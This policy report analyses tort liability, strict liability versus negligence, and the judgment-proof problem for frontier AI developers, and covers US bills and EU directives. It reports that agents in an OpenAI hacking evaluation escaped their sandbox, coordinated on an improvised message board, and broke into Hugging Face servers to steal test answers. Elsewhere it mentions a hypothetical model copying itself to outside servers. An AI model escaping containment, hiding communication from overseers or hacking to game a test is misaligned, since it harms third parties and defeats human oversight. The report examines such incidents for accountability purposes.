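# Liability as a tool for regulating frontier AI development, and the problem of developers who cannot pay

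## How liability gives AI developers a reason to take care

Tort liability is a legal duty to pay for harm wrongfully caused to others, which victims enforce by suing. It compensates people after an accident, and it also gives companies that expect to pay for the harm they cause a financial reason to prevent it. Some legal scholars want to use that incentive to govern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The incentive weakens when a developer could cause more harm than it can pay for, because a court cannot collect the rest. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

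### Costs that fall on other people

A developer that releases a new model collects the revenue and pays for the chips and the engineers. If the model then helps a terrorist group build a biological weapon, the harm falls on people outside the business. Economists call this a negative externality, and *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) treats it as the core policy problem of frontier AI. Even a developer that isn't reckless can spend too little on safety as a result. When its managers consider another month of testing, they compare what the testing would cost with what the company itself stands to lose from an accident. They leave out the harm to outsiders, so they stop testing too early.

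The standard remedy is to make the company bear the cost. A tax does this well for carbon dioxide, because economists can estimate the damage from an extra ton, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil argues that AI is the opposite case. Nobody can say how much risk a given decision inside a laboratory adds, so a tax is hard to set, but once harm happens, people will more often be able to trace it to a particular system and the company behind it. This favours making the company pay damages after the harm occurs. On this view, the awards themselves matter less than the developer's expectation of them while it is still deciding what to do.

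### The legal terms

A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. Most tort cases are decided under negligence rules, which make the injurer pay only if it took less care than the law required, known as due care. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* gives the example of a neighbour's dog that gets through a fence and damages a car. Strict liability makes the neighbour pay even if the fence was a good one. American courts reserve strict liability mainly for a few especially dangerous activities, such as blasting. Product liability, the law on injuries from defective products, mixes tort with contract, and some of its rules are strict while others depend on fault.

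Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss, and courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. A victim who wins against a developer can therefore usually collect only from the company.

### How much care a solvent developer takes

The standard account of how these rules affect behaviour comes from the Harvard economist Steven Shavell. His *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) works through an example with an accident that costs 100 and three levels of precaution. Shavell's injurers are motorists and dog walkers, but the same figures can describe a developer deciding how thoroughly to test a model before release. The figures in the table are in millions of dollars. Expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by its cost, and the last three columns show what the developer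 can expect to pay under each legal rule.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Bill with no liability | Bill under strict liability | Bill under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Extensive | 6 | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate testing is best for society because it costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 5, while extensive testing costs another 3 and reduces expected harm by only 2 more. Without liability, the developer does no testing, because testing costs money and brings it no return. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for all the harm it causes, so its expected total cost is the same as society's. It therefore chooses moderate testing, which minimizes that cost at 13.

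A negligence rule leads the developer to the same choice for a different reason. Suppose the court sets due care at the moderate level. A developer that tests less than this faces an expected bill of 15, while one that meets the standard pays 3 for testing and owes nothing if an accident still happens. Testing beyond the standard would only add to its costs.

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm. Society wants to minimise *x + p(x)h*, and *x\** is the level of spending that does so. A strictly liable developer pays *x + p(x)h* on average and so chooses *x\**. Under negligence with due care set at *x\**, a developer that spends less is liable for any accident. Its expected bill is then at least *x\* + p(x\*)h*, which is more than the *x\** it would pay to comply. Either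 way, a developer with enough money buys each precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. The American judge Learned Hand put the negligence standard in nearly these terms in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), writing that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of the loss times its size.

Efficient care can leave some risk in place. In the example, a one-in-ten chance of an accident remains, and under the theory that is the right outcome. The efficient level of care depends on how much harm an accident would cause. If the accident would cost 1,000 instead of 100, extensive testing would prevent a further 20 of expected harm for an extra 3, and a developer that expected to pay the full 1,000 would do that testing.

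### Whether to release at all

Care is how safely a company does something, and activity level is how much of it the company does, if any. For a frontier developer, care includes testing a model and guarding it against theft, while activity level covers how many models it trains and how widely it releases them. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) brought this distinction into the economics of accidents. The distinction matters because strict liability and negligence affect care and activity level differently.

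Suppose each release carries the risks in the table above and the developer tests moderately every time. The figures below use Shavell's numbers for the benefit from repeating an activity as the developer's gains from successive releases.

| Releases | Total benefit | After testing costs (what counts under negligence) | After testing costs and expected harm (what counts under strict liability) |
|---|---|---|---|
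| 1 | 40 | 37 | 27 |
| 2 | 60 | 54 | 34 |
| 3 | 69 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 71 | 59 | 19 |

The third release adds 9 in benefit, 3 in testing costs and 10 in expected harm, so society is worse off by 4. A strictly liable developer stops at two releases because it would pay for that harm. Under negligence, the developer has met the standard of care and owes nothing for accidents, so it weighs only the benefit of 9 against the testing cost of 3 and makes the third release. With no liability, it would skip the testing and make four releases. If *b(z)* is the benefit from *z* releases, the developer under negligence maximises *b(z) − zx\** and leaves out *zp(x\*)h*, the expected harm that remains after reasonable care.

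How much this matters depends on the size of that remaining harm. It is trivial for mowing a lawn, but it could be large for frontier AI because, as Weil points out, nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. A developer could follow every established practice and still release something dangerous.

Courts could in principle close the gap by treating excessive activity as negligent. They rarely try, because they would have to weigh the activity's benefits to everyone who enjoys it. Shavell compares setting a firm's proper output to running a centrally planned economy. There is an exception for a single act that is very dangerous even when done carefully and has little value relative to the danger. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives the example of driving down an icy mountain road. The release of one exceptionally dangerous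 model might qualify. Ramakrishnan similarly argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, that the more dangerous a model's capabilities are, the stronger the justification its developer needs for releasing it. If courts agree, the difference between the rules will be smaller for a few major releases than it is for everyday activities such as driving or dog walking.

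Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court cannot see or assess. A court can find out how fast a driver was going but not how often the driver usually checks the mirror, so a negligence standard covers speed but not mirror checks. Many AI safety precautions may be just as hard for a court to evaluate. Weil argues that reasonable care would require developers to adopt only well-established measures, whereas a developer that pays for every accident also gains from inventing new ones. Strict liability is also simpler to apply, because the court must establish the harm and its cause but not the right amount of testing.

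Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence, objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, even though they collect only part of the value of the good they do. For example, a medical chatbot might suggest a plausible but wrong diagnosis, after which the patient dies. If the developer must pay in every such case, regardless of fault, it may withdraw a tool that saves more patients than it harms. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits separately, and Ramakrishnan quotes Shavell (2018), *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, making the same point. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to make its model refuse any particular risky question, and that a subsidy targeted enough to correct this would take more expertise than any legislature is likely to have.

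That reply seems right for chatbots and other services that are valuable because they answer freely. It is weaker when a model harms outsiders without being asked for anything. Making a developer pay when its model escapes a test environment makes development more expensive, but it gives the developer no reason to make the model less forthcoming with patients.

### Customers and strangers

Developers have reasons other than the law to avoid hurting their own customers. Shavell illustrates this with a product that costs 10 to make. Without precautions, it causes each buyer 9 in expected harm; a precaution costing 2 cuts that to 3. In a competitive market, the careless firm charges 10 and the careful one 12. Buyers who know the risks add the expected harm to the price, getting 19 for the careless firm's product and 15 for the careful firm's, so they buy from the careful firm.

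If the same harm falls on strangers instead, the buyer compares only the prices, 10 and 12, and has no selfish reason to choose the careful firm, which loses business. Liability removes the careless firm's price advantage. Under negligence, all firms take the precaution and charge 12. Under strict liability, they charge 15, with the extra 3 covering the harm that the precaution does not prevent. People who value the product at less than its full cost to society then stop buying it.

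Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies the distinction to frontier AI. At one end, a user follows faulty advice from a model and suffers a minor loss. Such users can complain or switch to a competitor, and the developer's reputation suffers. At the other end, a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims are third parties who may never have bought anything from the developer, so without liability it has little financial reason to consider their losses, apart from the damage to its reputation. Ramakrishnan reports a similar accident, the first known case in which a misaligned model that a frontier company was using internally escaped and caused mischief outside.

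Trout reviews the economic literature and concludes that liability encourages care towards third parties more than towards customers. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but this argument draws on older work about pollution and consumer goods. The difference is one of degree, because customers can punish only the risks they know about. Shavell (2005) shows in *Liability for Accidents* that when buyers cannot tell one firm's safety from another's, no firm gains by taking care, so liability is needed. Few users of a chatbot can judge how well its maker tested it. Even so, some of the studies Trout reviews find that more liability has little or no effect on product safety, which gives some reason to expect a larger effect where the victims are third parties.

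### What the result depends on

These results hold in an idealised world where companies are rational and well informed and courts are accurate. Real-world evidence is thinner. In 2002, Shavell called the empirical work on liability and accidents "somewhat limited", and much of what he cited concerned cars. The theory also depends on four things happening after an accident.

For liability to give a developer a reason to take care, someone has to identify the injurer. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm, so a developer that expects the evidence always to fall short of that standard has no reason to fear liability. The victim then has to sue. In Shavell's example, the loss is 100 and a lawsuit costs 200, so the victim does not sue, and the injurer does not spend the 1 that would have cut the chance of the accident from 100% to 1%. If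 the case does reach court, the judge or jury has to find the developer liable when it should be. Under negligence, that requires judging due care correctly, and if the court asks for too little testing, the developer will do too little. Safety regulation, which sets requirements before any harm occurs, avoids some of these difficulties but has others.

Finally, the developer has to be able to pay, as Shavell's basic model assumes it can. A developer that skips testing faces an expected bill of 15 because it has a 15% chance of having to pay 100. If it has less than 100, its expected bill is smaller, and limited liability ordinarily prevents the victims from recovering the shortfall from its shareholders. The rest of this report is mainly about this condition, because developers are least likely to be able to pay for the accidents that would do the most harm.

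## What existing law reaches, and bills to widen it

A developer's ability to pay matters only if a court would hold the developer liable. American tort law has few rules written for AI, so judges have to fit new kinds of accident into existing categories. An incident in July 2026 is hard to fit into almost any of them. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No user had asked for the attack, Hugging Face had no part in the evaluation, and OpenAI had never released the model behind most of the activity.

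### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. It kept the agents in isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the system that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and broke in to get them.

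OpenAI published a fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's own monitoring flagged the attack on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

There had been earlier signs of trouble. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use a message board that agents had improvised to communicate. On July 4, heavy agent activity crashed the package system, and the security team rebuilt it. The people leading that response did not know about the message board. Testing resumed, and by July 8 the agents were online again.

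### Criminal law and the missing intent

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified to a Senate subcommittee about the incident. Ohm said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would make them read like an indictment containing a confession.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is a poor fit because prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended the unauthorised access. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the Act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thinks the companies' defence weakens with each incident, because a developer whose agents have already hacked someone can no longer say it did not know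 they could. But knowing that an agent can hack is different from intending a particular break-in, so Kajunju's point probably helps a negligence claim more than a prosecution.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Victims can also sue for damages under the hacking law, but they face the same difficulty over intent, as would anyone suing for an intentional tort such as trespass to another company's computers.

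### A negligence claim, element by element

Negligence does not require intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI breached the duty, and that the breach caused a loss that the law compensates.

Duty may be the weakest point in Hugging Face's claim. A company generally owes reasonable care to anyone whose body or property its conduct foreseeably endangers, customer or not. But American courts are much less willing to recognise a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, and Hugging Face's losses were probably largely staff time, investigation costs and exposed data. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Breaking into a company's servers should meet that test. If the agents had instead shut down a hospital's systems and patients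 had died, the difficulty in establishing a duty would largely disappear.

To show breach, Hugging Face could point to the warnings in May, the crash in July and the decision to resume a hacking test with reduced safeguards. Courts usually treat what employees learn at work as the company's knowledge, so it may not help OpenAI that the leaders of the July response had not heard about the message board. OpenAI could reply that it had kept the agents off the internet, that nobody knew about the flaw the agents exploited, and that developers need such tests to learn how dangerous their models are.

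According to an article in Lawfare, courts also generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence, and a breach of a safety statute can be conclusive. These rules help a plaintiff less when an industry is still working out how to contain its agents. After the incident, OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls, accepting that this would slow its research. Hugging Face might want to cite those controls as precautions OpenAI should have taken earlier, but American rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove negligence.

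Causation would be unusually easy to prove, because the agents left written reasoning and messages that record many of their steps. The agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own software. If Hugging Face had been careless too, most states would reduce its damages but still let it recover something. A court is also unlikely to treat OpenAI's software as an independent actor whose choices relieve OpenAI of responsibility.

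A human criminal could more plausibly fill that role. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, covers both harm that models cause and harm that people use them to cause. If a criminal had used a released model to attack Hugging Face, OpenAI would have argued that the criminal caused the loss. That argument fails if reasonable care would have included guarding against that kind of misuse. The victim must still identify a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have worked. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines someone bypassing a model's safeguards to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably escape liability if it had done all the standard testing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

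Ohm's comparison with an employee suggests another route, vicarious liability, under which employers must pay for torts that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The rule depends on the employee having committed a tort, which an AI agent cannot do because it is not a legal person. Courts could extend the rule by analogy, but they would then need a baseline for when an AI agent has been negligent, which is one of Ramakrishnan's reasons for preferring to judge the developer's own conduct. Weil is more worried by the gap. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports Weil's warning that an agent might do what would be a crime if a person did it, while existing law holds nobody responsible.

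### Whether a model is a product

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, considers product liability one of the most promising approaches to AI because it focuses on defects in the system itself. Another essay in the same Lawfare series objects that this draws attention away from the people who design, test and maintain the system. A victim would most want to examine those people's conduct in a case like Hugging Face's, where the central facts are what staff noticed and whether they resumed testing too soon.

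Tort law has long been hard to apply to software. Hyperdimensional describes an "implicit liability wall" around software companies, which exists because most tort liability concerns harm in the physical world and plaintiffs struggle to prove that something intangible caused it. That has begun to change, partly through lawsuits over chatbots.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed her product liability claim to proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court accepted that the app could be a product and that the claim concerned defects in its design, not the content of its speech. Because the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, it assumed the mother's allegations were true and did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The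 parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Other courts may follow the ruling but do not have to.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, the family of a 16-year-old who died by suicide makes similar claims about ChatGPT. The complaint contains only allegations and sets no precedent. Ramakrishnan counts both cases among the first major batch of lawsuits about foundation models, the general-purpose models that frontier systems depend on.

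*Garcia* and *Raine* both involve someone who used a released product and died. Hugging Face did not use OpenAI's research model, but that alone should not defeat a claim, because American product liability also protects bystanders. Two other differences matter more: OpenAI had not sold or distributed the model, and Hugging Face suffered no physical injury. Neither case shows how courts would treat those differences.

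Ramakrishnan says product liability may not cover internal use, storing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or releasing a model as open source. For example, a developer that let thieves steal its weights would not have put a defective product on the market. Negligence could still apply in such cases. Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that giving a model away provides no general immunity, since courts no longer exempt charities from liability for harm they cause.

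### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts apply strict liability to blasting and other activities that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. This liability does not require a product. Weil and the Duke law professor Keith Porcaro want courts to extend it to the development of frontier AI. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro presents the change as a modest step suited to a world where models doing routine office work occasionally hack infrastructure or scam people.

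If OpenAI argued convincingly that it had taken every reasonable precaution, it would strengthen the case for applying the doctrine, because its argument would be evidence that nobody can yet run such tests safely. The activity is also uncommon, since few companies test highly capable hacking agents with reduced safeguards. But courts generally reserve the doctrine for risks of serious physical harm, and Hugging Face would have to show that the test posed such a risk and that its own loss was of a kind the doctrine covers. Weil wrote in 2024 that negligence was the only basis for liability clearly available under existing law.

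The table shows how each doctrine would probably apply at different stages of a model's life.

| Stage | Negligence | Product liability | Abnormally dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Covers careless containment and weak protection against theft | Unlikely to apply before the developer sells or distributes the model | Arguable if training creates a serious physical danger that care cannot remove |
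| Internal use | Covers careless testing and monitoring, though perhaps not purely financial loss | Unlikely to apply, for the same reason | More plausible for rare, hazardous tests than for routine office work |
| Release | Covers inadequate testing, safeguards and warnings | Covers defects if the court accepts the model or app as a product | Harder to argue once use of the model is common |
| Misuse by a third party | Covers foreseeable misuse that reasonable safeguards would have prevented | Covers some foreseeable misuse of a defective product | Doubtful, because the user's choice comes between the developer's activity and the harm |

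Courts may eventually get more guidance from the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements. In October 2024 it approved a project, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, to draw up principles for AI cases from existing tort law. The project includes Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University.

### Strict liability as a reform

Much of the case for strict liability is that courts in negligence cases judge how carefully people acted, but rarely whether or how much they should have engaged in the activity. Weil compares a developer with the driver of a large SUV who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. A developer that had to pay for harm however careful it had been might hold a model back until safety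 practices improved.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence about design, training and safety decisions is inside the developer's laboratory. Its proposed state law, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their models. It has also drafted a product liability bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), which begins from the finding that existing product law has given inconsistent results for software and AI.

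Hyperdimensional warns that tort liability could halt the growth of the American software industry. Ramakrishnan worries that strict liability would discourage useful services such as medical advice, a concern that applies most strongly to released models. Weil replies that if a new system's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to pay for the harm and carry on.

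A business that installs an AI agent decides which accounts and tools the agent can access, often without the developer's knowledge. If the developer paid for every resulting accident, the business would have less reason to restrict the agent. The Future of Life Institute has the opposite concern, that developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller companies that cannot test or repair the underlying model. Holding each company responsible for the precautions within its control would address both concerns, but courts would have to determine which precautions each company controlled.

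Plaintiffs must still prove causation under strict liability, which may be difficult if a scammer could have done just as well with another model, or if several developers' systems contributed to the same loss. Weil accepts that some routes to harm are too indirect for any lawsuit. If one laboratory published details of its model and a competitor then rushed out a dangerous system, the victims could not realistically sue the first laboratory.

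Ramakrishnan proposes an intermediate rule that adds a malfunction doctrine to negligence. When a model behaves in a way that closely resembles a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would do much to solve the problem of evidence held inside laboratories. Hugging Face could rely on the break-in itself, even if OpenAI had published nothing about the warnings in May. That is an advantage because Ramakrishnan also expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. OpenAI's August account, for instance, contains much of what a plaintiff's lawyer would look for.

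Under a malfunction rule, a developer would not have to pay if it persuaded the jury that it took reasonable care. If the developer has enough assets to pay damages, whether that matters depends on how much risk remains despite reasonable care. Scarce assets change the comparison with strict liability. For internal tests of dangerous capabilities, the remaining risk may be large, the victims are mostly strangers, and users of released models lose little if the developer becomes more cautious. Strict liability is therefore easier to defend for such activities alone than for everything a chatbot says.

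### Three bills in Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new regulations, but members of Congress from both parties doubt that existing law is enough. Their proposals differ in whom they would make liable and what a victim would have to prove.

| Bill | Who could be liable | Standard | Remedies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Reasonable care for design and warnings; strict liability for defective, unreasonably dangerous products | Damages, court orders and civil penalties | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and referred to committee |
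| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Reasonable safeguards for developers; knowledge and recklessness for operators | Criminal penalties and civil liability | Announced in the Senate on October 1, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers whose agents cause harm | Liability even with reasonable care | Lawsuits by people harmed, including third parties | Discussion draft released in the House on October 7, 2026 |

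The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would write product liability for AI into federal law. It defines AI systems as products and counts unexpected skills or behaviours as part of their design. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, which would remove one of Hugging Face's main difficulties. A court could infer a defect from the circumstances of an accident if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident. Contract terms that waived rights or unreasonably limited liability would be unenforceable. Deployers, the companies or people that use a system, would be liable if they substantially modified it or deliberately misused it.

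Even so, the bill is poorly suited to the Hugging Face incident. A plaintiff alleging a defective design would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed "at the time of sale or distribution", but a model that never left the laboratory was never sold or distributed. The strict liability claim uses the same phrase. The section on who may sue also lists only attorneys general, individuals, their representatives and classes of individuals. A court might therefore refuse to hear a claim from a company such as Hugging Face, even though the bill refers to harm to businesses and defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation. In March 2026, Senator Blackburn's office circulated a broader AI bill with very similar liability provisions, but it would allow "private actors" to sue.

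Hawley's newer proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, targets hacking by AI agents. He and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced it in 2026 (Targeted News Service; Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, a standard close to negligence. *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) instead describes liability for "reckless design", which would ordinarily require a developer to have consciously ignored a serious risk.

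Under the test that 葉 describes, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents might be able to hack, because it was measuring that ability. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, a threat that does not depend on how much money their company has.

The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would go further. It concerns harm from AI agents (press release, Targeted News Service). Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Of the three proposals, Trahan's comes closest to the strict liability that Weil advocates and Ohm urged Congress to adopt.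 A victim in Hugging Face's position would not have to prove what OpenAI's staff knew in May or that another laboratory would have stopped the test.

### The European Union

EU legislation settles some of these questions. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness.

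The directive also makes proof easier. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it when the claimant shows that it is likely. The developer can try to rebut either presumption. It can also generally escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI systems whose makers do not fully understand them.

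Hugging Face would still have no claim, because only natural persons can recover under the directive. They can recover only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use professionally. A manufacturer also has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in September 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume a link between a defendant's fault and the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. A company that suffers a similar break-in in Europe must therefore rely on national rules, and its prospects may depend on which country's law applies. French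 law, for example, compensates purely financial loss much more readily than German law.

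## The judgment-proof problem

Even the strictest of these laws is weaker against a developer that cannot pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) set out the analysis that most later work starts from. Some lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof only if it has no assets, but Shavell's use of the term also covers a company with billions of dollars if it could cause more harm than it could pay for.

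### The model

As before, *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* the resulting probability of an accident and *h* the harm. Each extra dollar of care reduces the probability by less than the dollar before it. The new element is *y*, the developer's assets. Instead of *x + p(x)h*, a strictly liable developer now minimises

*x + p(x) · min(y, h)*

where *min(y, h)* means whichever of the two is smaller. If *y* is less than *h*, the developer behaves as though the accident would cost only *y*. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 exactly like one that creates a liability of $30,000.

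It follows that the developer takes too little care. Society gains from more care until the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. This happens where *−p′(x)h = 1*, with *p′(x)* being the change in the probability of harm from one more dollar of care. The developer stops where *−p′(x)y = 1*. Because *y* is smaller than *h*, it stops sooner, when another dollar of care would still prevent *h/y* dollars of expected harm. If the company has a tenth of the assets it would need, that next dollar would prevent $10 of expected harm. Care increases with assets, and below some level of assets the developer takes no care.

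### An illustration with a $100 billion accident

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm to outsiders. A $200 million safety programme would cut that chance to 0.5%. These figures are made up for illustration.

The programme reduces expected harm by 0.5% of $100 billion, or $500 million, so it is well worth its cost to society. For a strictly liable developer with $10 billion, a half-percentage-point reduction in the chance of losing that money is worth only $50 million. This is less than the programme costs, so the developer does without it.

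Under strict liability, the programme pays for itself only if 0.5% of the developer's assets is more than $200 million, which requires assets above $40 billion. Under negligence, assets above $20 billion are enough if a court would treat the programme as required care.

| Developer's assets | Saving from the programme under strict liability | Saving from the programme under negligence | Does the developer buy it for $200 million? |
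|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million | $100 million | Under neither rule |
| $30 billion | $150 million | $300 million | Only under negligence |
| $50 billion | $250 million | $500 million | Under both rules |
| $100 billion or more | $500 million | $1 billion | Under both rules |

The thresholds differ because the programme only cuts a strictly liable developer's risk of losing its assets from 1% to 0.5%. Under negligence, it removes the risk entirely, since a developer that buys the programme owes nothing even if the accident happens. More generally, if a precaution costs *c* and cuts the probability of an accident from *p₀* to *p₁*, a developer needs assets of *c/(p₀ − p₁)* to buy it under strict liability but only *c/p₀* under negligence.

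In this example, a developer with $45 billion buys the programme even though it could not pay for the accident, because it must buy the whole programme or none of it. Shavell shows that when a developer can choose any amount of care, strict liability leads it to take too little whenever its assets are less than the harm. Under negligence, the developer takes full care once its assets reach a threshold that is lower than the harm.

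Negligence has the greatest advantage over strict liability for precautions that remove only a small part of the risk. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.9%, preventing $100 million of expected harm. A developer needs $50 billion in assets for the precaution to be worth buying under strict liability, but only $5 billion under negligence. Many AI precautions could reduce risk this little if Weil's doubts about making highly capable systems safe are justified.

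But negligence has this advantage only for precautions that a court knows to require. A developer with $10 billion would still spend up to $50 million under strict liability on an unfamiliar technique that halved the risk, but nothing under negligence. Limited assets therefore strengthen the case for negligence where standards are clear, but do little to weaken the case for strict liability where developers have to work out for themselves what makes a model safer.

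### Too many risky releases

A judgment-proof developer also takes on too many dangerous activities. It releases a model whenever the benefit, *b*, is greater than *x + p(x)y*, where *x* is its spending on safety, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident and *y* is its assets. Society gains only if *b* is greater than *x + p(x)h*, where *h* is the harm an accident would cause. The developer with $10 billion skips the safety programme and has a 1% chance of losing that $10 billion, so its expected liability is $100 million. It releases the model if it expects to gain more than that, even though the release imposes $1 billion of expected harm on other people. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

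A negligence rule does not solve this, because even a developer with ample money pays only for the programme. It therefore releases the model for any gain above $200 million, although the programme and the remaining expected harm together cost society $700 million. The developer with $10 billion releases the model for any gain above $100 million, and its release is also more dangerous.

At $30 billion, under negligence, the developer buys the programme, which makes each release safer, and releases the model for any gain above $200 million. Under strict liability, it doesn't buy the programme, but it has an expected bill of $300 million and so holds back releases that would bring in less than that. Strict liability therefore prevents releases that would bring in between $200 million and $300 million, which negligence would allow. Which rule is better depends on how many releases fall in that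 range.

### Why the developer does not insure

Liability insurance could in principle restore the missing incentive, because a fair premium makes the company pay for the expected harm in advance. But a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. For a 1% risk of $100 billion in harm, a fair premium for full cover is $1 billion. Without insurance, the developer with $10 billion expects to lose only $100 million. The other $900 million of the premium would pay for compensation that the developer would never have had to provide.

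A smaller policy would not help the developer either. With less than about $90 billion of cover, the victims would receive the insurer's payout and all of the developer's assets, and the developer would still be ruined. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral company, one that cares only about average gains and losses, therefore buys no insurance. A risk-averse company buys full cover if its assets are above a critical level and none if they are below it.

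The corporate law scholars Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, think it reasonable to treat a parent company as risk-neutral, because it may have many other businesses and its shareholders can spread their money across other companies. That reasoning is weaker for a developer with a single business whose founders have most of their wealth in it.

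Under a negligence rule, nobody in the model buys insurance, because taking the required care is cheaper than insuring against liability for not taking it. But cautious companies do have a reason to insure, because court decisions are uncertain. Accidents also vary in size, and Shavell notes that a company may therefore want only partial cover. A developer might insure against lawsuits it could pay for itself, but not against a catastrophe.

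### When the money for safety would have gone to victims

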